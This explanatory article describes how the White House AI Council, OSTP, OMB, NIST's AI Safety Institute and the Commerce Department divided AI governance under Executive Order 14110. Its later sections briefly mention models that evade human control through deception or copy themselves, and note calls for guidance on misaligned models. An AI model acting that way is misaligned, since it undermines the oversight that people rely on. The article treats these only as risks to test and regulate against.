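# How the White House AI Council worked with OSTP, OMB, the AI Safety Institute and other federal bodies

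## Federal AI bodies before October 2023 and the order that created the council

The White House AI Council was a committee of cabinet members and senior White House officials that coordinated the US government's work on artificial intelligence from 30 October 2023 to January 2025. President Biden created it in section 12 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It ended when President Trump rescinded that order.

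The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Little of this work fell to the council. Biden assigned most of it to particular officials and agencies, who already had the legal powers, staff and money, and the council's job was to coordinate them. The council could not write rules, fund programs or overrule departments, so its importance depended on its dealings with the offices that could.

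### What OSTP, OMB and NIST can do

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, advises the President, brings agencies together and writes frameworks, but it does not regulate companies. The order's provisions on synthetic DNA show this limit. Biden told the OSTP director to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers of made-to-order genetic material to screen what they sell and to whom. The pressure on suppliers had to come from the agencies that fund life-science research, which were to make buying from a compliant supplier a condition of their funding within 180 days of the framework.

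The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has more power because it oversees agencies' budgets and management and can issue instructions that agencies have to follow. Those instructions don't bind private companies. In this case, they also didn't cover independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, because the order's definition of "agency" leaves them out. Biden could only encourage those regulators to act.

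The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special advisor on AI, called it "totally non-regulatory" in *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The order used the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. Buchanan explained in the Washington AI Network's *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan*, a June 2024 podcast interview, that another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, held that authority.

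Section 10.1(b) of the order most clearly connects the work of OSTP, NIST and OMB. OSTP had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, and NIST had published an AI Risk Management Framework in early 2023. Both were voluntary, and neither office could require agencies to follow them. Biden told OMB to draw on both for a set of required minimum practices wherever federal AI affects people's rights or safety. Examples included checking data quality, looking for discriminatory effects, telling people that an agency is using AI, and offering human review of a bad decision. OMB issued the requirements in its March 2024 memorandum, M-24-10.

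### The bodies that already existed

OSTP, OMB and NIST all have a basis in statute, but the council rested only on an executive order. A President can undo an earlier order by signing a new one, whereas a body required by statute remains in law until Congress changes it, even if a President neglects it. Some bodies created by order do last. The National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level science committee, was created by a 1993 order and has outlasted several changes of party in the White House.

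In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted seven bodies with a major role in overseeing federal AI work. Six of them were older than the council.

| Body | Start | Basis | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | November 1993 | Executive order | Advises the President on science and technology; oversees the Select Committee on AI |
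| Select Committee on AI | June 2018 | White House charter, redone in 2021 to fit a 2020 law | Coordinates federal AI research and education |
| AI R&D Interagency Working Group | July 2018 | Part of an existing federal computing research program | Coordinates AI research among 32 agencies |
| National AI Initiative Office | January 2021 | Statute (2020) | Supports the Select Committee and the National AI Advisory Committee; handles public outreach |
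| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | January 2021 | Executive order | Brings outside scientists' advice to the President |
| National AI Advisory Committee | April 2022 | Statute (2020) | Brings outside experts' advice on AI to the President and the National AI Initiative Office |
| White House AI Council | October 2023 | Executive order | Coordinates agencies' AI policies |

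OSTP had a central role in most of this. Its director co-chaired the Select Committee, with the other chair rotating each year among the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. The National AI Initiative Office, which was part of OSTP, did the committee's administrative work. But the committee dealt with research. It worked on a strategic plan, access to data and computing power, and a yearly proposal for a joint research budget. Its charter did not cover questions such as how the housing department should treat tenant-screening software or what the Pentagon should do with language models.

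The government's own use of AI had a different problem, delay. GAO reported in December 2023 that OMB had still not produced the required guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow from it. Finishing the guidance required a senior official who wanted it done, and more committees would not obviously have helped.

The Blueprint was the best-known product of the older arrangement. Alondra Nelson, who led OSTP for much of 2022, wrote it with her staff, and it came out that October, just before ChatGPT. The 73-page document had no legal force. Nelson worked under Reed's guidance, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile of him from 2 November 2023. The draft spent months awaiting White House approvals. The final version was more lenient toward law enforcement, allowing that principles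 such as transparency might apply differently there, which alarmed advocates worried about police use of facial recognition. The chief of staff's office was therefore already involved in OSTP's AI work a year before the order gave Reed a formal title for it.

### Reed, Prabhakar and Buchanan

Reed's background was in policy, not technology. He had run President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council and served as Biden's chief of staff when Biden was vice president. He later advised Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, and helped write California's 2018 privacy law. In Biden's White House he was the deputy chief of staff responsible for policy. Two other deputies handled operations and the implementation of laws Congress had already passed.

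Arati Prabhakar became OSTP director in October 2022. She also held the rank of assistant to the President, according to a participant list for a May 2023 meeting with the heads of AI companies (White House, 2023). Besides Reed and Prabhakar, the list includes the Secretary of Commerce, the national security adviser, the domestic policy adviser and the director of the National Economic Council. Section 12 later gave all of those posts a place on the council.

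Reporting from that summer describes the chief of staff's office as in charge. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN story of 20 June 2023, reported that senior officials had been meeting on AI two or three times a week since the spring. OMB was working on guidance for agencies. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his team handled cybersecurity and talks with the G7 countries. Other officials were listing regulations that might already apply to AI. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, set the pace, and one official called him an "accelerator". A press round-up, the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers in San Franscisco, California* (2023), includes a similar description of Zients "overseeing a process" to develop quick decisions. By July, an executive order was being prepared, according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for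 more AI authority* (2023).

According to the Politico profile, Reed chaired the meetings, which were scheduled three times a week in the Roosevelt Room. Prabhakar, Sullivan and Lael Brainard, the National Economic Council director, came regularly, and Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, had taken part. The profile also credits Reed with leading the creation of the order. Prabhakar's share is less clear because neither article describes a division of labor between her and Reed, though she spoke to reporters about the work and ran the office behind the Blueprint.

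These accounts agree with one another and with the White House official whom MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted that June on how often the meetings took place. The accounts are not fully independent, since most of the detail came from people inside the White House, but they make it fairly clear that the council formalized something that was already happening. The Roosevelt Room group was mostly White House staff, and the order brought in the departments.

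Buchanan appears in neither the CNN story nor the Politico profile, so the evidence for his role in the months before the signing comes mostly from his own later account. He had been a Georgetown professor working on cybersecurity and AI before he joined the White House in 2021, where he handled technology and national security on the National Security Council staff. He became special advisor on AI in June 2023 and, like Reed, worked from the chief of staff's office. In the podcast interview, he said he worked with AI companies on the voluntary safety commitments they made that July. Section 12 does not mention his post.

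### Section 12, clause by clause

Clause (a) establishes the council within the Executive Office of the President. Its function is "to coordinate the activities of agencies across the Federal Government" in formulating, developing and communicating AI policies, dealing with industry about them and carrying them out on time. The clause covers AI policies in general, "including policies set forth in this order", so the council's remit was wider than the tasks listed in the order.

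Clause (b) makes the deputy chief of staff for policy the chair. Reed filled that role, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) records him convening the council that January. Biden chose someone who worked down the hall from him and had no agency of his own to defend, rather than the OSTP director, who already co-chaired the Select Committee. That choice mattered because the members disagreed. According to the Politico profile, national security officials focused on Russian and Chinese military uses of AI, while economic officials worried about other countries' rules stifling American companies.

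Clause (c) lists 28 members besides the chair:

- **Department heads (14):** State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Transportation, Energy, Education, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security.
- **Other agency and military leaders (5):** the heads of the Small Business Administration, the US Agency for International Development and the National Science Foundation, the Director of National Intelligence, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
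- **White House officials (9):** the directors of OMB, OSTP and the Gender Policy Council, the President's advisers on national security, economic policy and domestic policy, the Vice President's chief of staff, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the National Cyber Director.

Any of them could send a designee. A cabinet-level membership on paper is therefore no guarantee of cabinet secretaries in the room.

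Interior is the only cabinet department missing from the membership list. The list also omits the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration, which is odder because the order gave both of them urgent work on hiring and technology purchasing. The last item in clause (c) let the chair fill such gaps by designating or inviting the heads of other agencies, including independent regulators. Clause (d) let him form subgroups of members or their designees.

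NIST had no seat on the council either, although the Secretary of Commerce did. The order likewise assigned the big technical tasks, such as writing guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately attacking an AI system to find its flaws), to the Secretary "acting through" the NIST director. NIST formally reached the council through the Secretary or whomever she sent, as did the AI Safety Institute that Commerce later set up inside NIST.

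Section 12 does not give the council a budget, staff, meeting schedule or deadline. It does not require the council to report to anyone or give it power to direct an agency. Such a power cannot be inferred either, because under Section 13 nothing in the order affects the authority that the law gives to a department or its head, or OMB's functions on budgets, administration and legislative proposals. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, kept any legal powers she already had, even if the council disagreed with her. Section 13 also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so an outsider could not sue to make the council meet.

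The White House AI Council does not appear in the rest of the Federal Register text. The "interagency council" in section 10 is the Chief AI Officer Council, a separate body that OMB chaired and that dealt with agencies' own use of AI. OMB had to consult that body before issuing its guidance, but the order did not require any official to consult the White House AI Council. The reports it required went to the President, the national security adviser, OMB and others, but not to the White House AI Council.

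The order gave its few firm assignments at this level to the office of Reed, the council's chair, rather than to the council itself. Section 4.8 put Reed and the national security adviser in charge of preparing a National Security Memorandum on AI within 270 days. Section 10.2(b) required him to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists within 45 days.

The council's lack of authority to instruct the agencies mattered less than it might seem, because Biden had already given them their instructions. The council needed someone to notice when deadlines were slipping and to settle disputes, and a chair from the chief of staff's office could take a stubborn case to the President. In the CSIS transcript, Buchanan said that when that office cares about something, "the government does move much faster". He was talking about his own office and may have overstated its effect, but his account of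 where the council's influence came from is plausible. If he is right, that influence depended on particular people and would end when they left.

### "In coordination with" and "in consultation with"

The order assigns most shared work using two phrases, "in coordination with" and "in consultation with". Section 3 defines 33 terms but neither of these phrases. The drafters treated them as different, because they used both in the same sentence. Under section 10.1(b), the OMB director issues guidance to agencies "in coordination with" the OSTP director and "in consultation with" the Chief AI Officer Council.

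Coordination most naturally means working something out together, and consultation means asking for views and then deciding. In both cases, the official who "shall" act is responsible for the task. OMB signs the guidance, OSTP helps draft it, and the agencies' AI officers can comment.

The same pattern runs through the order. The Secretary of Commerce set the technical thresholds at which AI developers had to report to the government, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. They could object, but she made the decision. For DNA screening standards, NIST had to coordinate with OSTP, whose framework it was building on, but only had to consult the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. When Biden wanted two offices to share a task equally, he named both as the subject of the sentence. In section 10.2(a),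 for example, the OSTP and OMB directors together identify which kinds of AI specialist the government most needs to hire.

The order sets no rule for resolving a deadlock under either phrase. It does not specify whether OMB could have issued its guidance if OSTP had refused to agree to it.

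## The council, OSTP and OMB from November 2023: meetings, hiring and rules for agencies

White House officials told GAO, for an audit published in September 2024, that the White House AI Council met about every four to six weeks. At that pace it would have met six to nine times by the end of June 2024. GAO gives no agendas, decisions or attendance for these meetings, so it is unclear how often members sent substitutes.

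The best-documented meeting took place on 29 January 2024. The White House announced that day that Reed "will convene" the council, and that agencies had reported finishing every task due within 90 days of the order. The announcement was written before the meeting, so it doesn't record what the members decided, but it lists what agencies had already done. For example, nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. The National Science Foundation had launched a pilot program giving researchers computing power and data from 11 federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners.

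The council's contribution to this work was probably to press departments to finish on time, since they had to report to Reed every few weeks. This is an inference, but it fits Buchanan's account of how the chief of staff's office moved work along.

### The hiring task force

Reed's office also convened the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, whose work is better documented. It first met on 17 November 2023, almost four weeks before the order's deadline. Officials told GAO that it met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024. Its members came from OSTP, OMB, the National Cyber Director's office, the White House personnel office, the councils of agencies' personnel and data chiefs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's technology purchasing.

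OSTP and OMB chose three priorities for hiring: using AI to improve public services, building the capacity to regulate AI, and strengthening AI research. The task force's list of people to recruit included data scientists and software engineers, but also sociologists, civil rights lawyers and recruiters.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which had the legal power to change hiring rules, gave agencies authority on 29 December 2023 to hire directly for four types of technical job through 2028. In February it explained how they could use existing bonuses, student loan repayments and special pay rates. It also organized a shared search for data scientists. Ten experts from nine agencies agreed on the skills the job needed, OPM posted the advertisement, and agencies could hire from one pool of qualified applicants.

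By February 2024 the government's AI jobs page had brought in about 2,300 applications. OMB reported that agencies had hired more than 150 people since the order, and in April it expected 94 more by the summer. Officials gave the task force much of the credit for the rise in applications. But GAO's audit has no comparable figures for earlier years, and the total includes "AI-enabling" staff, who can include lawyers and program managers. It is hard to tell how many the agencies would have hired anyway. Still, the hiring figures are closer to a measure of the order's results than most of the other evidence, which concerns meetings and documents.

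### The Chief AI Officer Council

On 12 December 2023 OMB convened the Chief AI Officer Council, again ahead of the order's deadline. OMB chairs the council, and the OSTP director is vice chair. It works on agencies' own use of AI, except in national security systems.

Its core members are the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on financial management, plus the Director of National Intelligence. Interior, OPM and GSA therefore had seats, although they were not on the White House AI Council's list. Until an agency appointed a permanent Chief AI Officer, an official at about the level of assistant secretary represented it.

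The Chief AI Officer Council had more practical work than the White House AI Council. OMB used it to share templates, testing methods and lessons from AI incidents, so that two dozen agencies would not each have to work out the same procedures. The evidence that it met is also a little firmer, because OMB showed GAO an invitation to the first meeting, whereas GAO relied on officials' statements for how often the White House AI Council met.

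### How OMB wrote M-24-10

The most important product of this period was M-24-10, OMB's rules for how agencies govern and use AI. The guidance was long overdue, because Congress had required it in the AI in Government Act of 2020. Shalanda Young, the OMB director, released a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so most of the drafting must have come earlier.

The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB had to consult, first met six weeks after the draft guidance came out and a week after public comments closed, so it could influence only the revision. OSTP's influence is harder to judge, because only Young signed the guidance and OMB presented the choices as its own in its published explanation. Young and Prabhakar could also have raised the guidance in the White House AI Council, which had no formal role in producing it.

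OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its response to public comments, reports 208 submissions. Many commenters thought that agencies could not put the safeguards in place by 1 August 2024, so OMB moved the deadline to 1 December. The concession was reasonable, but it meant that the main requirements would take effect only seven weeks before the end of Biden's term.

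The draft, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required each large agency's AI board to meet at least quarterly. The final version, which Young (2024) issued under the same title on 28 March, required only two meetings a year. The draft also required AI to be the "primary role" of a large agency's Chief AI Officer. The final version changed this to "a primary role", which made it easier to appoint someone who already ran the agency's computer systems. Some commenters had wanted such double appointments allowed only temporarily.

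OMB tightened other rules. Commenters worried that Chief AI Officers could too easily waive requirements for their own agencies, so OMB made them recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons for it. It also added more kinds of facial recognition to the list of sensitive uses.

OMB turned down requests to ban particular uses of AI, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, arguing that the memorandum already told agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. It also refused to promise that it would make budget approvals depend on compliance, saying that it had other methods of oversight and saw no need to commit to that one. This second refusal seems more important, since influence over budgets is OMB's strongest means of influencing agencies.

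One commenter doubted that OMB could legally order an agency to stop using an AI system. OMB cited the 2020 law, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and its older authority over how agencies manage information. The 2020 and 2022 laws define "agency" more broadly than the order does, so M-24-10 also covered the independent regulators that the order had left out.

### What agencies had to do

Young gave every agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer. Each of the 24 large agencies also had to set up an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary or an equivalent official as chair and the Chief AI Officer as vice chair. The board had to include the people responsible for privacy, civil rights, security, law and budgets. Agencies had 180 days to publish a plan for complying.

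Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year and identify the risky ones. The Defense Department could report totals instead of listing individual uses, and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the inventory and the safeguards.

M-24-10 defines two classes of risky use:

- **Rights-impacting AI** produces an output that is "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization, where the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to important services.
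- **Safety-impacting AI** produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

A use can belong to both classes. An appendix lists purposes that OMB presumed to be risky, such as controlling electrical grids, screening tenants or predicting who will commit a crime. A Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system only after a written risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

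Systems in either class had to meet the minimum practices that the order had told OMB to base on OSTP's Blueprint and NIST's framework.

| Class | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting or safety-impacting | Assess the purpose, risks and data; test in realistic conditions; get a review from people who did not develop the system | Monitor performance; repeat the human review and testing at least yearly; reduce new risks; train operators; provide human oversight; inform the public |
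| Rights-impacting only (in addition) | Check for discrimination and reduce it; consult affected communities | Monitor for discrimination; tell people about adverse decisions; offer human review; let people opt out where practicable |

An agency that had not done this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system until it complied, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant an extension of up to one year for a particular use if the agency applied before 15 October. The agency's own Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

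Waivers were the weaker part of the design because agencies only had to tell OMB about them, whereas extensions needed OMB's approval. An agency's own official therefore decided whether its work was too important to interrupt. Publishing the reasons for a bad waiver would have embarrassed the agency without preventing the waiver.

### An example: facial recognition at an airport

Suppose the Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, wants to use cameras to confirm travelers' identities at checkpoints. Homeland Security would first check that the cameras were not part of a national security system, since M-24-10 does not apply to those. It would then enter the project in its inventory and decide whether the project was rights-impacting.

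That decision depends on how the system works. The appendix lists "one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces", which means comparing one face with many others. It also lists biometric checks that determine who may cross the border. A camera that compares a traveler's face only with the photo on their ID does not clearly fit either description. Homeland Security would then have to apply the general definition, which covers decisions that significantly affect privacy or access to transportation. It might argue that a human officer makes the real decision, but that argument would be weak if officers nearly always followed the system's result.

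If the system is rights-impacting, Homeland Security would write down the benefit it expects and what could go wrong. It would test the cameras in real airport conditions, including lighting and crowds, and compare error rates across demographic groups. An office that had not helped develop the system would review the results. If the cameras failed more often for one group and Homeland Security could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop relying on them for decisions.

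At the checkpoint, the agency would have to tell travelers that AI was in use and give them an easy way to choose a manual ID check. It would also have to let anyone wrongly rejected by the system appeal to a person. The Chief AI Officer could waive the right to opt out if manual checks would be less fair or would impose "undue hardship" on the agency. The right also does not apply to AI that an agency uses solely to prevent fraud or investigate crimes, although other federal rules may still require an alternative when an agency uses biometrics to verify identity.

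If the work was unfinished on 1 December, Homeland Security would have to switch the cameras off unless it had an extension from OMB or a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer.

### Did agencies do everything on time?

GAO examined 13 of the order's requirements on managing AI and hiring staff, and found that agencies had fully implemented them all by June 2024. This is good evidence that agencies acted on the order. But GAO looked at only a small share of the order's tasks, choosing requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and had "clear deliverables". Agencies are most likely to complete such requirements, and auditors can check them most easily.

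Some of the 13 were also easy to meet. One was to establish the White House AI Council, which GAO treated as complete as soon as Biden issued the order. Another required the Technology Modernization Board, which helps select agency technology projects for funding, to "consider" giving priority to AI. GSA officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO counted that as full implementation. GAO also counted OMB's yearly instructions on AI inventories as fully implemented, although the updated version was still a draft.

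GAO checked whether agencies had done what the order asked. It could not measure whether M-24-10 had made any federal AI system safer, because the safeguards were not yet due. GAO concluded that the government was "better positioned" to coordinate its AI work, which is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding about results.

Buchanan went further at CSIS on 9 December 2024, saying of the order's tasks, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time." At least one case appears to contradict him. The order gave GSA 90 days, until late January 2024, to "develop and issue" a framework for prioritizing generative AI tools, such as chatbots and coding assistants, in FedRAMP, the program that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. According to GAO, GSA issued the framework on 27 June, five months late.

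The same case casts doubt on the White House's January announcement that agencies had completed all the 90-day tasks. GAO writes that GSA "finalized and issued" the framework in June, so a draft may well have existed in January. Officials may have counted that draft as completing the task, although the instruction was to issue the framework.

The National Security Memorandum on AI is a less clear case. It was due in late July 2024, and Buchanan said in December that it had come out a couple of months earlier. Reed and the national security adviser could have given Biden a proposal on time and finished the final version later. The overall record was probably good but not quite as good as Buchanan described, with most work done on time and some drafts counted as finished.

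Agencies moved more slowly on older AI requirements. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about AI duties that mostly came from earlier laws and orders. By August 2024 three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because several agencies had planned to finish at the end of the year, but it suggests that White House attention made a difference and that tasks outside the new order got little of it.

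### The dispute over regulatory status

One of those recommendations led to an open disagreement between GAO and OSTP. Under an earlier OMB memorandum, M-21-06, agencies with power to regulate AI had to review that power and submit plans. OSTP and the Select Committee on AI had to determine which agencies these were. In December 2023, GAO found that OSTP had not told the agencies which of them the memorandum covered, and recommended that it send them a list.

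OSTP refused, arguing that an executive order from President Trump's first term required it to determine which agencies were covered but not to inform them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. GAO replied that some agencies hadn't known they were on the list and were therefore unsure what they had to do. GAO raised the matter again in an August 2024 letter to Prabhakar, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), which listed it among eight recommendations deserving her personal attention.

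OSTP may have been right about the law, but GAO had the better practical argument. Sending a list takes almost no effort, and an agency can't carry out a duty it doesn't know it has. The White House AI Council could also have settled the question at a meeting, since Prabhakar and the heads of many regulating departments were members, but GAO does not report that it did.

The recommendation later lost its priority status, with no sign that OSTP had followed it. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) removed two items from the OSTP list after reassessing their urgency, and the remaining areas no longer included AI regulation. AI regulation is also missing from the list that GAO (2026) published in June.

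## The AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department and outside advisers in 2024

M-24-10 applied only to the government's own AI. Biden had much less power over the models private companies were building, and he gave most of the work on them to the Commerce Department. Commerce then set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do a large part of that work.

### An institute the order does not mention

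Section 4.1 of Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register, gives the safety tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and the order does not mention the institute. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on developing AI safely, start work on tests for dangerous capabilities, and give developers procedures for red-teaming. Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a new institute the week Biden signed the order, while attending an AI safety summit in Britain with Vice President Harris, though she could have left the work to NIST's existing AI staff. The department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), put the institute in charge of the government's work on AI safety, especially testing the most advanced models.

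Buchanan said later that the institute "came out of the executive order". Its workload did, but its legal basis was a decision within Commerce. *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an appeal for legislation by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the department could change or close the institute as easily as it had created it. Rescinding Biden's order, however, would not by itself abolish the institute.

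The institute started with little money. Szakal (2024) reported to NIST's outside advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that Congress had cut funding for NIST's research programs from $890 million to $857 million for fiscal year 2024. NIST planned to move up to $10 million of that $857 million, a little over 1%, to the institute. The Center for AI Policy noted that Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had each announced more funding for their own institutes.

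For 2025 the administration asked Congress for another $47.7 million for NIST's AI work. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, her May 2024 testimony to a House committee, NIST director Laurie Locascio put the total for the order's goals and the institute at $50 million. She warned that things would get "very, very tough" without more money, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Congress did not provide the increase. In March 2025 it extended the 2024 funding arrangement to the end of September, as the technology policy group Public Knowledge (2025) noted in a letter to the House. Neither Reed nor the council could make Congress fund the institute, though the White House could support it in its budget request.

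### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Commerce

In February 2024 Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly to run the institute. Kelly came from the National Economic Council, where she worked on technology and financial regulation. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* credits Kelly with leading the work on the order's domestic provisions, including those on competition, privacy and workers. Reed, Brainard and Prabhakar, who had once run NIST, praised the choice in statements.

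Kelly was a policy lawyer, so others provided technical leadership. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, became chief technology officer. Raimondo later added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Buchanan described Christiano as one of the people who invented some of AI's fundamental techniques.

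Kelly worked under Locascio, who worked under Raimondo, and only Raimondo had a seat on the White House AI Council. But Kelly had just spent months working on the order with council members, so she probably did not need a formal channel to reach them.

Much coordination could happen inside Commerce, where Raimondo could settle disputes among offices without going to Reed. Besides NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department includes the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had to study models whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.) Biden also told Raimondo to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models on their machines.

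### Which companies had to report

The reporting requirement covered "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

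It is hard to apply this definition to a model before anyone has tested it, let alone before its developer has finished training it. Section 4.2 therefore uses computing power as a stand-in until Commerce sets its own technical conditions:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
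| A computing cluster | Machines in one data center, with network links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would probably take a few weeks to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. At full speed it would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, but real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller specialized model could still help someone design a pathogen.

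Computing power is easy to count, and a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts training a model. But it is a crude measure of danger, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold.

Companies above the reporting threshold had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft, and the results of their red-team tests.

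### How the institute was supposed to shape the questions

The order linked the institute to the reporting requirement by making companies report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report any tests they had already run in certain areas, such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

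In his June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network, Buchanan said the Bureau of Industry and Security had the legal power to demand answers, and the institute would publish its testing guidance by the end of July. "We will then build our questions to the companies" on that guidance, he said. He also expected companies to change their testing because they would know what the government was going to ask.

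This was a sensible way to divide the work. The bureau, which mainly handles export controls, knew how to compel companies to answer but was not an obvious place to find experts on testing language models. The institute was hiring those experts but had no power to compel companies. This may have helped it, since companies are more likely to share an unfinished model with scientists than with a regulator.

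But the bureau's first questions went out too early to draw on the testing guidance. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. Kelly did not yet have her job, and the guidance was six months away.

### The draft guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order. Its voluntary recommendations start before training, when a developer would list the ways particular people might misuse the planned model, such as a criminal group using it to automate cyberattacks. For each one, the developer would estimate how much damage the group could do and how much the model would add to what existing tools offer. The developer would also predict the model's abilities from those of similar models, decide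 how much risk was unacceptable, and plan to change course if the risk rose above that level. It would test the model and add safeguards before release, then monitor it afterward.

The draft acknowledges that no one can measure these risks well. A model may do well on a cheap test of dangerous knowledge but be much less useful under realistic conditions. Someone who wants to build a weapon also needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver it, so a test score alone isn't enough to estimate how likely an attack is.

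The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long worried about humans losing control of advanced AI, welcomed the draft but objected to its scope. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it asked for future guidance on accidents and on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. This was a fair point, because guidance about malicious users covers only part of what the order addresses. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models includes models that evade human control, and its interim list of tests includes self-replication.

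Whether the institute met its deadline depends on whether a draft counts, as with GSA's late framework for generative AI. The institute has a stronger case than GSA because the relevant clause refers to "coordinating or developing guidelines", which a draft arguably does. NIST also released final versions of three other documents that day, including a generative AI companion to its risk framework, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

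### The reporting rule

The bureau's survey asked for information only once, so on 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. The bureau would keep the answers confidential.

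The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the network speed threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau would send follow-up questions to each company that notified it, and the institute's guidance could most naturally have an effect through those questions.

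The link between the bureau and the institute looks weaker in the proposal than in Buchanan's account. When the bureau summarized the order's demand for red-team results, it left out the words about NIST's guidance. To explain which tests it wanted to know about, it repeated the order's interim list almost word for word and added a broad category for other information on safety, reliability and national security. The bureau might still have used the institute's work in its follow-up questions, but it did not commit to doing so.

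The bureau also had to explain why a law about military supplies applied to companies making chatbots. The Defense Production Act lets the President study whether American industry can support national defense, and earlier presidential and departmental orders had delegated that power to the bureau. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance systems and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them and how reliable the models were. It also said the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons. The reliability argument is fairly convincing, but the weapons argument takes the law further from its usual purpose, and a company challenging the rule in court would probably have started there.

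Public comments closed on 11 October, just over three months before Biden left office. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule in that time. The institute's guidance also remained a draft. The institute released a second version in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

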